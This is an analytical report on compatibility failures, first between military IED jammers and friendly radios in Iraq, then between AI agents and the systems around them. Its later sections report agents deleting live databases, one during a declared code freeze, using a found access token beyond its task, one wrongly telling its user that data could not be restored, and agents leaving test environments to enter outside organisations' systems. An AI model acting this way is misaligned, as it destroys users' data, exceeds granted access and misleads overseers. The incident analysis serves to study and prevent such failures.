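A rough calculation with partly invented figures gives an idea of how many deaths a pause would have caused. Suppose radio triggers caused half of those deaths, one vehicle in ten had a jammer, and a jammer stopped half of the radio-controlled bombs it met. A perfect jammer on every vehicle would then have prevented about four deaths every two weeks, ignoring the lives that existing jammers already saved. Holding back all the jammers on hand for two weeks would have caused 4 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.2, additional deaths. With a jammer on every vehicle, the same pause would have caused two. This assumes that the factory kept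 working, so that the pause delayed only the sets already built.

Testing early would therefore have put fewer lives at risk than testing late. In March 2003 only five Warlocks were in Iraq, guarding against a threat to oil wells that never appeared. Planners could not have known it wouldn't appear, and five jammers might have mattered a great deal. But soldiers' deaths were a much weaker reason to skip a test in the spring and early summer of 2003 than a year later.

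The 2006 dispute over the backpack jammer is an example of the late version. A member of Hunter's staff reported from the test range that 163 runs remained, and Hunter accused retired General Montgomery Meigs, then head of the Pentagon's counter-IED effort, of delaying equipment that troops needed. At ten runs a day, the rate assumed earlier for the jammer combinations, 163 runs would take about 16 days. Meigs answered that the jammer was not ready and that problems with Duke had disrupted the schedule. Troops did not get the chosen model until about spring 2007. Hunter was right that the delay did harm, but much of it apparently came from a shortage of range time, and cancelling the remaining tests would not have made the jammer work.

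### What a two-week test in 2003 could have found

A useful test would have needed little equipment or time. Engineers could have put a Warlock Green on a Humvee with its normal radios, parked a second vehicle some distance away, and checked each link with the jammer off and on. Testing six friendly systems (two voice radios, Blue Force Tracker, a satellite navigation receiver, and the control links for a robot and a drone) at five distances and three jammer settings would have required 90 tests, or nine days at ten tests a day.

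That would have shown which friendly systems on the list, if any, Green blocked completely, and roughly how much range the others lost. The remaining days would have been enough to try two Greens together and to see whether a radio on the same vehicle could stop Green from blocking a test trigger.

The test could not have included Red, so it would not have exposed the deadly embrace. It also would not have reproduced the radio signals from Baghdad's doorbells and taxis. Its results would have gone out of date whenever engineers raised the power or changed the settings to deal with new triggers, and at least part of the test would have needed repeating each time.

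A test before fielding would not have fixed the interference either. The Navy was still asking industry in January 2007 for a device to let jammers and radios work together, so nobody could have installed one on a Humvee in 2003. The immediate product would have been a page of instructions on which radios the jammer blocks, how far away a vehicle has to be for its radio to work, and when to switch the jammer off. Crews in the winter of 2004–05 had no such instructions. With test results in the summer of 2003, the Army could also have started looking for a compatible radio or a better filter before it bought thousands of jammers.

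## How jammers and radios were made to work together

Neither a jammer's maker nor a radio's maker can make the two compatible on its own, even if each product works well, because compatibility depends on everything that transmits or receives in and around the vehicle. A new radio, a stronger jammer or a change of settings can undo it. Someone therefore has to be responsible for the whole set of equipment, measure how well it works together, and measure again when it changes. The Pentagon gave the Navy the coordinating role for jammers around the start of 2006.

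### Why the Navy had a head start

Navy engineers called the ground vehicle "a ship on wheels" because it was crowded with equipment like a ship. The Navy had long dealt with such crowding, and it had an organisation for handling the interference it caused on ships. According to NSWC Dahlgren, that organisation keeps a database of more than 1,100 interference problems observed over several decades. Each entry lists the equipment causing the interference, the equipment affected, the symptoms and any known fix. Engineers put a problem in category 1 if the affected system can't do its job, category 2 if it does the job badly, and category 3 if the interference is mostly a nuisance.

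For every ship that might have the problem, the database shows whether engineers have predicted it, confirmed it or fixed it. For the two more serious categories, the engineers also write a step-by-step test, which usually involves watching the affected system while someone switches the suspected source on and off. Without such a list, many crews in Iraq in 2005 must have discovered problems that other crews already knew about.

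The Navy had its own failures. Virginia Hudson, who headed the laboratory's electromagnetic department, wrote that programmes sometimes consulted her engineers only after designing a system and installing it on a ship. Fixes last longer on a ship, where the antennas stay in place, than in a convoy, where the mix of vehicles, radios and jammers could change from one patrol to the next.

### Specialists in Baghdad

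Captain David Harrison, a naval officer, spent the winter of 2005–06 in Baghdad looking for a way to fix the jammer problem. He reported that ground units needed people who understood electronic warfare. He and Colonel Kevin Lutz, who commanded the counter-IED brigade in Iraq, calculated that the units would need nearly 300 of them. The Navy agreed to provide them, and the first 33 reached Baghdad on 15 April 2006 after brief training in Washington state, Atkinson reports. Hundreds more followed. By November there were 295 Navy and 26 Air Force specialists in Iraq, according to the military news site StrategyPage (2006). The site is not the strongest source, but its count fits Harrison and Lutz's estimate.

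The sailors had little to build on. Major Kalie Rott, an Army officer, said in Route Fifty's *Army shores up EM spectrum skills* (2007) that the Army's electronic-warfare capability had "rested on the shoulders of one contractor" at the start of the two wars. Captain Matthew Rapp, whose platoon faced bombs almost daily, said in Fox News' *Navy Specialists at Front of IED Fight* that the Army issued jammers to soldiers and expected them to figure out how the devices worked. Until the sailors arrived, nobody had made sure that patrols took the jammers with them.

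The specialists taught soldiers to use the jammers, maintained the equipment and adjusted settings and antennas. Not all of them had a background in jamming. Loyd's *Electronic warfare officers keep Soldiers safe* describes two who served with one Army brigade, a Navy nuclear engineer and an Air Force officer who normally directed aircraft and had taken a month's course. If a month of training was enough to make someone useful, the Army could probably have started much earlier.

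Specialists could reduce interference considerably without new hardware. In the earlier worked example, a jammer 3 metres from the crew's antenna left the message only 0.5 dB stronger than the jamming, and the radio needed 10 dB. Suppose a specialist finds the crew a frequency at which the receiver picks up 15 dB less jamming. The message is then 15.5 dB stronger than the jamming, and the crew can hear the distant radio again, provided the jammer isn't overloading the receiver's first amplifier. If new jammer settings later cover that frequency, the link fails again, so someone has to compare the radio plan with the jammer settings whenever either changes. In 2006 the settings changed often.

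It is hard to say how many lives the specialists saved. Fox News reported that monthly American deaths from IEDs had fallen from a peak of 90 in May (apparently 2007) to 17, and that the military gave the sailors part of the credit. But that peak came about a year after the first specialists arrived, and much else in the war had changed by then. Rapp's account is better evidence of the specialists' value, because a jammer left at the base cannot protect anyone.

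### Building the skill into the Army

The Army set up an Electronic Warfare Division in April 2006, the month the first Navy specialists reached Baghdad. A month later, the Army's vice chief of staff ordered that electronic warfare become a permanent skill of the service, according to *Army initiates electronic warfare capability* (Ey, 2006). A three-week course for soldiers in battalions and smaller units opened that October, as did a six-week course for those in brigades and above. *Army Upgrades Its Electronic Warfare Training* (Kruzel, 2007) reported that the Army planned to replace most of the Navy advisers with soldiers by March 2008.

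The handover from the Navy to the Army took longer. The Army relied on the Navy for electronic-warfare officers in Iraq until 2009, and its first class of electronic-warfare warrant officers graduated that July with eight members, according to *First electronic warfare warrant officers graduate* (Young, 2009). The Navy-led squadron formed in Baghdad in May 2006 was still responsible for fielding and maintaining the jammers in January 2010, according to DVIDS's *Service members bring electronic warfare to the ground in Iraq*.

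Creating a new Army career caused part of the delay. Planners listed the tasks an electronic-warfare specialist would perform and found that no existing job covered more than half of them, according to *Army Readies for Electronic Warriors*, an article from AFCEA, a professional association for military communications. The Army estimated that it needed 3,728 specialists but had funding to train only 1,664. Commanders didn't have to send anyone to the pilot courses, and the organisers struggled to fill them in the middle of two wars.

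The Army approved an electronic warfare career field in early 2009. Findlater (2009), in *Army creates electronic warfare career field*, quotes General Peter Chiarelli, who had commanded ground forces in Iraq, as saying that the Army had "learned the hard way" in 2006. Ohab (2009), in *Technology, Threats Accelerate Army Focus on Ground Electronic Warfare*, reports that by 2009 the military had trained more than 2,000 specialists from all the services and taught more than 55,000 soldiers to use the jammers.

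At about the same time, the Army's Signal Corps, which runs its communications, created a separate career for spectrum managers, who plan which frequencies units use. Electronic-warfare specialists plan the jamming. This division of labour is sensible, but the two groups have to work from the same plan, or a headquarters will repeat the old split between the people buying radios and the people buying jammers.

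Skills also lapse when training stops. A course in Kuwait for newly arrived units with jammers had run since 2010, but it stopped for ten months during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the National Guard.

### The filter for Blue Force Tracker

Blue Force Tracker was harder to protect by planning alone, because a crew can't pick another frequency for a satellite link. The tracker needed new hardware. NSWC Dahlgren tried several prototype filters with some success, but the work sped up when the Army office in charge of the tracker joined, because it could order the manufacturer to build a version with a filter inside. An Army research centre provided test facilities and experienced staff, and the new version reached the field within months.

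Since the filter worked, much of the trouble was probably overload from strong signals on other frequencies rather than jamming in the tracker's own channel. A filter also suited the tracker because it listened to one narrow band, so nearly everything else could be blocked. A voice radio that hops over a wide range of frequencies needs either a wide filter, which lets in more jamming, or one that retunes with every hop, which tends to be bulky and expensive. The tracker's filter did little to help the voice radios.

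Navy engineers designed specialised filters and barriers to reduce interference with other equipment, and worked on antenna positions, cable shielding and grounding. The main remedy for jammers that disturbed one another was to have them take turns transmitting. A radio benefits from this only if it can fit its messages into the gaps.

### Testing jammers before buying them

The military also began to consider compatibility when it chose new jammers. Navy engineers sat on the selection boards, examined the competing designs and explained the test results to the other members. In the NSWC Dahlgren collection, Larsen, Mearns and Pitts describe tests of whether a jammer could stop a bomb, whether two different jammers could still stop it when run together, and whether a vehicle's other electronics could work while the jammer was on. Engineers used the results to write operating procedures and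 set requirements for the next generation of jammers.

Testing compatibility can change which jammer looks best. In the earlier patrol example, bombs kill 10 people per 1,000 patrols if nothing stops them, and losing the radio completely costs 5 lives. If a jammer stops a share *s* of the bombs and blocks a share *b* of urgent calls:

deaths per 1,000 patrols = 10 × (1 − *s*) + 5 × *b*

Here are two invented candidates:

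| | Bombs stopped | Urgent calls blocked | Deaths per 1,000 patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jammer A | 90% | 100% | 6.0 |
| Jammer B | 80% | 25% | 3.25 |

A board that saw only the bomb tests would choose A, although B would save more lives. B's real advantage might be even larger, because crews would be more tempted to switch A off.

Engineers also tested whether a jammer's transmissions could set off ammunition, ignite fuel or harm people nearby, and gave troops safe distances for vehicles carrying jammers.

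NSWC Dahlgren reported in 2009 that versions 3.1 and 3.2 of the CREW equipment performed better than earlier ones and were more compatible with other systems. The laboratory had helped write the requirements, so its assessment was not independent. But as far as the public record shows, engineers examined the compatibility of these later jammers before troops received them, which they had not done with the first Warlocks.

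### Predicting interference

Engineers could test only a small share of the possible combinations, so they used software to estimate the effects of the rest. The Naval Research Laboratory's simulation program calculated signal strengths along a convoy's route and could check a jammer against friendly radios, coalition jammers and civilian networks. The Federal Aviation Administration used it to analyse whether jammers on American test ranges would interfere with commercial aircraft's communications and navigation, according to Sjoberg and colleagues. The laboratory also intended to give the program to all the services for rehearsing missions and planning routes.

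The Navy had another program, AESOP, which sailors already used to plan radar and radio frequencies before a voyage. Engineers added CREW jammers to it so that planners could see how badly jamming would weaken radio links, given the terrain and weather. Planners could also check for intermodulation, the mixing of two signals into new frequencies. By 2013 the Army had its own planning tool. According to Military Times' *new gear puts electronic warfare on the offensive* (2013), it predicted possible interference before a mission so that officers could find ways around it.

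All such predictions depend on accurate technical records of the equipment, including transmitter power and receiver sensitivity. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the AESOP team found that the official records were out of date for some Navy equipment. Most of the Navy's permissions to use frequencies in the Gulf of Mexico had also expired.

Even one wrong number can make a plan fail. If a record lists a jammer's power as a tenth of the true figure, the program will overestimate the signal-to-jamming ratio by 10 dB. A link that needs 10 dB and has a predicted 12 dB would really have 2 dB, and the crew would not discover the problem until they were on the road. A planner can add a safety margin, but a large one rules out many links that would have worked.

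### Had the conflict been resolved by March 2007?

General Wallace made the strongest claim that the problem had been solved. In March 2007, he said of the Navy specialists' work, "For the present, it has certainly solved the problem," according to Route Fifty. Only two months earlier, the Navy had asked industry for a technical fix.

Wallace and the Navy could both have been right. Wallace was describing procedures that specialists had taught soldiers for choosing frequencies so that jammers and radios didn't conflict, while the Navy wanted equipment that needed less planning. Industry is very unlikely to have designed such equipment and delivered it across Iraq in two months, so the improvement Wallace described almost certainly came from better procedures rather than new hardware.

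But the Navy still thought the problem serious enough to request help about nine months after specialists began arriving. If the specialists did end the conflict between jammers and radios, they must have done so very late in 2006 or afterwards. The lack of complaints on Wallace's trip was also weak evidence. Soldiers may not have mentioned a blocked radio to a visiting general, or may have got used to working around it. The specialists went to battalions that needed assistance, so the places he visited may have been among those with the most help.

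Colonel Laurie Moe Buckhout, who ran the Army's Electronic Warfare Division, gave a more careful assessment in AFCEA's *Iraq Hones Army Electronic Warfare*, probably a few months after Wallace spoke. The article describes the interference as largely resolved, but says that some friendly communications systems were still vulnerable and that working with the other services' equipment was still a problem. Its account of these problems is more believable because Buckhout had every reason to stress the progress.

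The same article gives firmer evidence of the earlier damage than the Navy's request does. It reports that jammers had disabled satellite navigation as well as Blue Force Tracker, and that Red Crescent ambulance crews in Iraq had been unable to use their communications.

The U.S. Army's *Army releases Electronic Warfare field manual* reports that in December 2007 Lieutenant General Raymond Odierno wrote to the Army's vice chief of staff that the need for a full-time electronic-warfare officer "cannot be over stated". This is consistent with Wallace's claim, which was limited to the present, but it suggests that the solution depended on keeping the specialists. In Afghanistan, an Air Force major serving with a Polish battalion told AFCEA that some battalions' electronic-warfare officer was a "one-person-deep shop", responsible for planning, training and maintenance. If that person left without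 a replacement, the battalion could lose much of its ability to keep jammers and radios working together.

By the spring of 2007, much of the equipment probably still had interference between jammers and radios, but units with a good specialist could probably manage it. Saying more would require knowing what share of radio calls failed before and after the specialists came, which neither Wallace nor Buckhout reported.

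### JCREW and counter-drone jammers

The U.S. Navy says the versions of JCREW, the current joint system, for vehicles, soldiers on foot and fixed sites share hardware and software. This makes compatibility easier to manage, because three versions form only three pairs of different types, compared with 91 for the 14 types of early 2006, and one programme can change all three together. Older jammers did not disappear at once, however. In 2021 the U.S. Army's *Task Force Phoenix in the fight against RCIEDs* listed four earlier types, two for vehicles and two for soldiers to carry.

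Defence Blog, in an article based on material from the manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, credits JCREW with "seamless blue force communications", meaning that friendly radios keep working. This is a sales claim, not a measurement. A useful figure would be how much range a particular radio loses when the jammer is running on the same vehicle, but that may well be secret. Pentagon policy now requires compatibility, so someone probably tested for it, although earlier programmes often ignored similar rules.

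Domestic spectrum coordination seems better than it was when the first Warlock jammers were deployed. GAO's *Spectrum Management* (2026) finds that responsibility for spectrum is still spread across the Department of Defense, but that the department generally follows good practice when coordinating frequencies with other agencies. Officials and companies told GAO that the department gets the frequencies it needs while addressing concerns about interference. However, GAO reviewed frequency assignments, and a jammer that works well within that system can still block the radio beside it.

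Using jammers against drones makes compatibility harder. A bomb's trigger and a soldier's radio are usually different products, so engineers may be able to block the trigger without blocking the radio. A hostile drone and a friendly one may be the same commercial model, with the same control link and satellite navigation. A filter on the friendly drone can't help, because the jamming arrives on the same frequencies as the drone's commands. The jammer's operator can aim it away from the friendly drone or switch it off while the drone passes, but has to know where the drone is. A drone steered through an optical fibre has no radio control link to jam, although it may still depend on satellite navigation.

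The number of devices is growing too. The Congressional Research Service's *Ground Electronic Warfare* cites one analyst's count of 235 counter-drone products from 155 manufacturers by February 2018. Some were hand-held devices that jam both radio and satellite navigation. The same report describes an Army vehicle that uses a variant of the Duke jammer against enemy communications. Tests of Duke against roadside bombs would not show how this variant affects friendly radios, because the variant has different targets and has to reach farther.

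According to Breaking Defense's *'California jammin'* (2026), Russian forces in the war in Ukraine have used commercial jammers, some costing as little as $20 online, alongside military ones. Probably nobody tests whether a $20 jammer interferes with a neighboring unit's drones, and planning software can't account for the jammer unless somebody reports that a unit has it.

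## Documented cases of AI agents disrupting existing systems

An AI agent works through a task with limited human direction. The model inside it only produces text, and a program around the model carries out some of that text as commands, such as reading a file or changing a database. The program returns the results to the model, which then produces the next command, and this continues until the model produces a final answer or something stops it. The damage an agent can do therefore depends on its tools and passwords as well as on the model.

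*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, tends to reserve "agent" for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems, but acknowledges that the distinction is not always clear. A script that runs the same commands every night is not an agent, because a person chose the commands beforehand. A scraper, which downloads web pages in bulk by following links, usually isn't one either.

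"Existing systems" here means databases, cloud services, websites, code repositories and other agents that were already in use when an agent began working among them. An agent can disrupt them by misusing its legitimate access, overloading a shared resource, or reacting to another agent.

Some incidents involving AI agents are deliberate attacks. Others are errors by one model that would be wrong in any setting, such as a wrong sum in a tax return. A third kind is the unplanned interaction, where the harm depends on the combination of the agent and its surroundings, even if each works roughly as its designers intended. Real incidents often combine an error with an interaction. To separate the two, an investigator can ask whether the same error would have done much harm in a differently arranged system.

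### Damage through legitimate access

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, which lets customers build software by describing what they want, deleted the live database of an app that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building for SaaStr, a community for software businesses. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted live data and called this unacceptable (Fortune, 2025). The deletion is therefore well established, but many of the details come only from Lemkin.

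Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and according to SaaStr he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. But Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so it was only an instruction in a conversation. The platform also kept development work and live customer data in a single database, which Lemkin had not realised. If the agent had run the same command in a separate test database, it would have done little damage.

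The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Fortune reports that the agent, when questioned, admitted to "panicking" after some database queries came back empty. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model's plausible explanation of an action may not describe what led to it, and this agent had already been wrong about the backups.

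Neither account mentions testing the agent alongside live data during a freeze, which would probably have exposed the shared database immediately. Within 72 hours, Masad announced that Replit would separate development from live data, so the change was evidently feasible. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent reads live data through a read-only copy.

A deletion in April 2026 is a clearer case of an unplanned interaction. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted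 the database, but the volume held PocketOS's live data.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for Railway, explains why nothing stopped the deletion. The agent had found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's machine. Railway's programming interface immediately carried out any deletion request that came with a valid token, with no way to undo it. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to reverse the decision.

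The interface worked well for the scripts it was built for. A person writes a script in advance and can check what it will delete, so Railway could reasonably treat a command with a valid token as intended. The agent chose its command in the middle of a task, based on a guess about what the volume contained. That was a mistake, and a careful engineer would have checked first. But the mistake did so much damage because the interface relied on someone having checked the command in advance, and nobody had checked the agent's.

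Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, blamed Railway more than the agent. He objected that the token gave access to everything and that the backups had disappeared with the data. Railway replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that its setup process did not make the choice obvious. It also recovered the whole database and said the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware published Crane's side before the recovery, when he had only a three-month-old backup and his customers were rebuilding their bookings from payment records, so its headline suggests a much larger permanent loss than actually occurred.

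Railway continuously tests its own assistant, which must show deletions to the user for review. Abdelwahab does not mention any test of other companies' agents on the older interface. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to that interface.

### The dispute over Amazon's outages

Amazon disputes press accounts of its outages much more strongly than Replit or Railway disputed theirs. In February 2026, the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud unit, in December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

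Amazon agrees that there was an interruption but attributes it to a misconfigured role that gave somebody more permissions than they should have had. It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts by default. A spokesperson told The Stack that the problem was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

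These explanations are compatible, because Kiro's permissions limited what it could do and its output determined which of those actions it took. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers had not obtained the second person's approval that such changes normally require. So a rule written for engineers stopped applying when an agent did the work. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which would guard against mistakes by both engineers and agents.

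It is less clear whether there was a second outage. The Financial Times reported an earlier one involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. In its reply to the newspaper, Amazon referred to "both instances" and said the earlier one had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. It later publicly called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Most likely there was an internal incident, and the disagreement is about whether it counts as an AWS outage. A Reuters summary in The Standard puts both outages in December, but the Financial Times dates only one to that month.

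A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". None of the accounts mentions a test of Kiro with permissions as broad as the engineer's. A 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 was far more serious and took many customers' websites and apps offline, but nobody in these accounts links it to an AI tool.

Amazon also said it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved and that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them, but it gave no error rates. Two outages are not enough to judge the tools without knowing how many changes the tools made. If they made half of all changes and caused half of all outages, they would be no more dangerous than engineers working by hand.

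The argument between "user error" and "AI error" is partly about which of two necessary conditions to call the cause. Suppose that agents take *N* actions on live systems, that a share *e* of the actions are destructive mistakes, and that the surroundings let through a share *g* of those mistakes. Then:

expected incidents = *N* × *e* × *g*

As a hypothetical example, if agents took a million actions, made one mistake per 100,000 actions, and worked in a system that let through one mistake in ten, the expected number of incidents would be one. Making the agents ten times more reliable would reduce that number to 0.1, and so would making the system let through a tenth as many mistakes. Both the maker of the agents and the operator of the system can therefore truthfully say that the other could have prevented most of the harm. If the agents then took ten times as many actions, either improvement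 would be canceled and the expected number would return to one.

The formula assumes that mistakes are no more common where protection is weak. That may be too optimistic, because people who give an agent vague instructions may also give it too much access. If so, the expected number of incidents would be higher than the number calculated from the average figures.

Amazon's shopping website had a separate series of failures in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four high-severity incidents in one week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. An internal document prepared for a meeting had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Ars Technica (2026), in *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*,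 reports that the briefing note also mentioned new uses of AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established".

Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that AI-written code caused none of them. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. In another statement, quoted by Fortune (2026), the company said the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had let a user's error spread too far. The two statements are consistent only if the agent's advice doesn't count as part of the cause, which is a strained reading.

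In this case, the agent drew on a page that staff had stopped maintaining, and the engineer acted on the result. The agent changed nothing itself. An experienced colleague might have known to ignore the page, but nothing marked it as unreliable for a program that read everything. The briefing note comes close to an admission that Amazon had not settled how to test such uses. Amazon denies the Ars Technica headline's claim that it introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools.

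Existing systems can also disrupt agents. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026) examines agents that are working correctly when the platform restarts, replaces or shuts down the program they run in. Cloud platforms do this routinely, and ordinary web software usually copes because it keeps its records elsewhere, but an agent halfway through a long task may depend on information that the restart erases. The study compares the documented requirements of agent software with the documented guarantees of platforms, looking for faults that neither maker would find by examining only its own product.

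### Overloading a shared resource

An agent or other program can disrupt a system with limited capacity without making any mistake, just by adding to the demand on it. The clearest evidence concerns scrapers, which should not be counted as agents. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that the bandwidth used to download its images and videos had grown by 50 percent since January 2024, mainly because of automated programs collecting material for AI models. Bots accounted for 35 percent of page views but 65 percent of the traffic that was most expensive to serve.

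The difference arises because large websites keep copies of popular pages in data centres near their readers, but fetch rarely read pages from a central one, which costs more. People tend to read the same pages, while scrapers read everything. If Wikimedia's two percentages are measured in comparable ways, a page view by a bot is about three and a half times as likely to be expensive as one by a person (65/35 divided by 35/65).

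No developer could have found this problem by testing their scraper alone, because one more visitor makes almost no difference to Wikipedia. Wikimedia's figures are good evidence that automated readers can strain a public website. Agents that browse the web on a user's behalf add to the same traffic, but the figures do not separate them from scrapers, so it is hard to tell from them how much agents contribute.

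Software maintainers are short of time rather than bandwidth. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free data-transfer program used on a vast number of devices. In July 2025 he estimated that about a fifth of the security reports sent to the project that year were worthless text written by AI, and that only about 5 percent of all reports identified a real vulnerability. If three people each spend half an hour on a report, the team spends about 30 hours for each real vulnerability it finds. In January 2026 Stenberg announced that the project would stop paying the cash rewards that had attracted many of the reports.

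Many of those reports probably came from people who had pasted a chatbot's answer into a form, which does not involve an agent. Some senders were presumably careless and others dishonest, so the case is also hard to classify as either accident or abuse. But in the autumn of 2025 Stenberg also praised a researcher whose AI-assisted tools had led to dozens of fixes in curl. Better tools may even increase maintainers' workload, because repairing a genuine flaw takes more work than closing a worthless report. Nobody could have tested the effect on curl in advance, since it depended on how many strangers would send reports.

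Agents can also overload a service by failing to stop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops with no firm limit. The scan flagged 74 loops, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects, or about 0.7 percent of the total. That share is a minimum, because the review covered only the loops the scan had flagged.

In one of the confirmed loops, a program requests a plan from a model and tries to read the answer. If the answer is in the wrong format, the program discards the error message and repeats the request until it gets a readable plan. On a developer's test cases, the first or second answer is probably readable, so the fault stays hidden. But if the model never produces a readable plan and each attempt takes two seconds, the program will make 18,000 requests in ten hours.

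These were faults in code, not observed outages, and most would be plain errors by one agent's developer. They begin to involve other users when the requests go to a shared service. Some of the loops arise when one agent's message sends execution back to another agent, so each step looks like a sensible response to the one before.

In a 2026 study, researchers gave working AI agents lasting memory, let them interact with several people and with each other, and tried to make them fail through impersonation, manipulation and demands on their resources. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and some consumed resources uncontrollably. Because the researchers provoked these failures, the study is evidence of what agents can do under attack, but not of how often they do it unprovoked. *Agents of Chaos*, the paper reporting the study, also notes that little evidence exists about agents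 that run continuously among real people and other agents.

### Agents reacting to one another

The best evidence of failures caused by agents reacting to one another comes from experiments, since none of the incidents at Replit, PocketOS or Amazon involved such interactions. Hammond and colleagues classify these failures by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may end up in conflict, and agents that are supposed to compete may collude.

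Their driving experiment tested agents that shared a goal. They trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American rules, under which drivers move right to let an emergency vehicle pass, and another on Indian rules, under which drivers were to move left. A separate model described each traffic scene, and the two trained copies chose what to do. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for two copies without this training.

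With only 40 runs each, the true failure rates could differ noticeably from 78 and 5 percent, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. Training had better prepared each specialised model for its own country, where it would have done well among drivers who followed the same rule, but had made the pair much worse at sharing a road. As with two jammers in a deadly embrace, the fault appeared only when the two operated together.

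The experiment is weaker evidence of how often such clashes would occur, because Hammond and colleagues chose two conventions they knew to be incompatible, used models that are now several generations old, and gave the drivers no chance to agree on a side beforehand. They expect better communication between agents to remove many such failures. It would help least where agents have only a moment to react or have no sign that they need to agree on anything.

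*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests agents whose interests partly conflict. Five agents running on the same language model fish in a simulated lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch and can discuss it, and the remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If the agents take a combined 50 tons a month, the stock recovers fully and they can keep fishing indefinitely.

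Slight overfishing is enough to deplete the lake. If each of the five agents takes 12 tons a month instead of 10, they catch 60 tons and leave 40, which grow to 80. The second month's catch leaves 20 tons, which grow to 40, and in the third month the agents take everything. Twelve tons might look moderate to an agent considering only its own share. Across the study's three scenarios, all but the most powerful models failed to sustain the resource, and the best model succeeded in fewer than 54 percent of runs.

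The fishing agents damaged a shared resource without exceeding their permissions, even though they could see the stock fall and discuss it. Agents that share a website or a database may not be able to do either. But most real services have an owner who can set quotas, and the simulation had none. The 2024 models it tested were also far weaker than those of late 2026. The strongest of them did best, so later models would probably do better.

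The best-documented example outside the laboratory predates AI agents and involved trading programs that followed rules written by people. On 6 May 2010, in what became known as the Flash Crash, American share prices fell sharply and recovered within about half an hour. US regulators found that high-speed trading programs had traded more than 27,000 futures contracts in 14 seconds, mostly with one another, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. Hammond and colleagues include the crash among their case studies because each program responded to the others' trades.

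Hammond and colleagues wrote in their February 2025 survey that AI systems were "developed and tested in isolation", even though they would soon be interacting. Groups of advanced agents were still rare then, and many of those that existed worked in tightly controlled settings such as automated warehouses. Large teams of agents have since become common, so the shortage of field evidence is harder to excuse.

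### The disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and entered other organisations' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Unlike the agents at Replit and Amazon, these agents had no permission to use the systems they entered. For the organisations affected, the incidents were therefore closer to attacks than to accidents caused by an authorised user. Tests meant to find problems before release had themselves affected outsiders.

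The European Commission responded in October by requesting information from both companies. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes her remarks from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission's AI Office had judged the documents the companies voluntarily disclosed insufficient. It also wanted to know whether the agents had reached any organisation based in the EU.

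On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Two days later, Stanciuc quoted a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only sent requests and was "currently assessing" the replies. No formal investigation had been announced by then. If the Commission found a breach of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, it could fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

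The Act may not apply, because it exempts research. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), lawyers had already questioned that reading in October. If the exemption covers these tests, the Commission would have firm authority over a model once it was on the market, but perhaps none over a test in which the same model had already entered someone else's systems.

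## How far the jammer case applies to AI agents

The comparison between jammers and AI agents amounts to a prediction about where harmful interactions will come to light. It has five steps:

1. A new component enters an environment that it shares with older systems.
2. The people responsible for it test it mainly on its own.
3. Some failures exist only in the combination.
4. Urgency or competition shortens the testing.
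5. So harmful interactions will come to light in use, among people who did not choose the risk.

The conclusion holds whether or not the claim about haste is true. If some failures occur only in the combination and nobody tests it, people can discover those failures only in use, however long the other testing took. Haste is still relevant because it may explain why nobody tested the combination, and may indicate whether more time would help.

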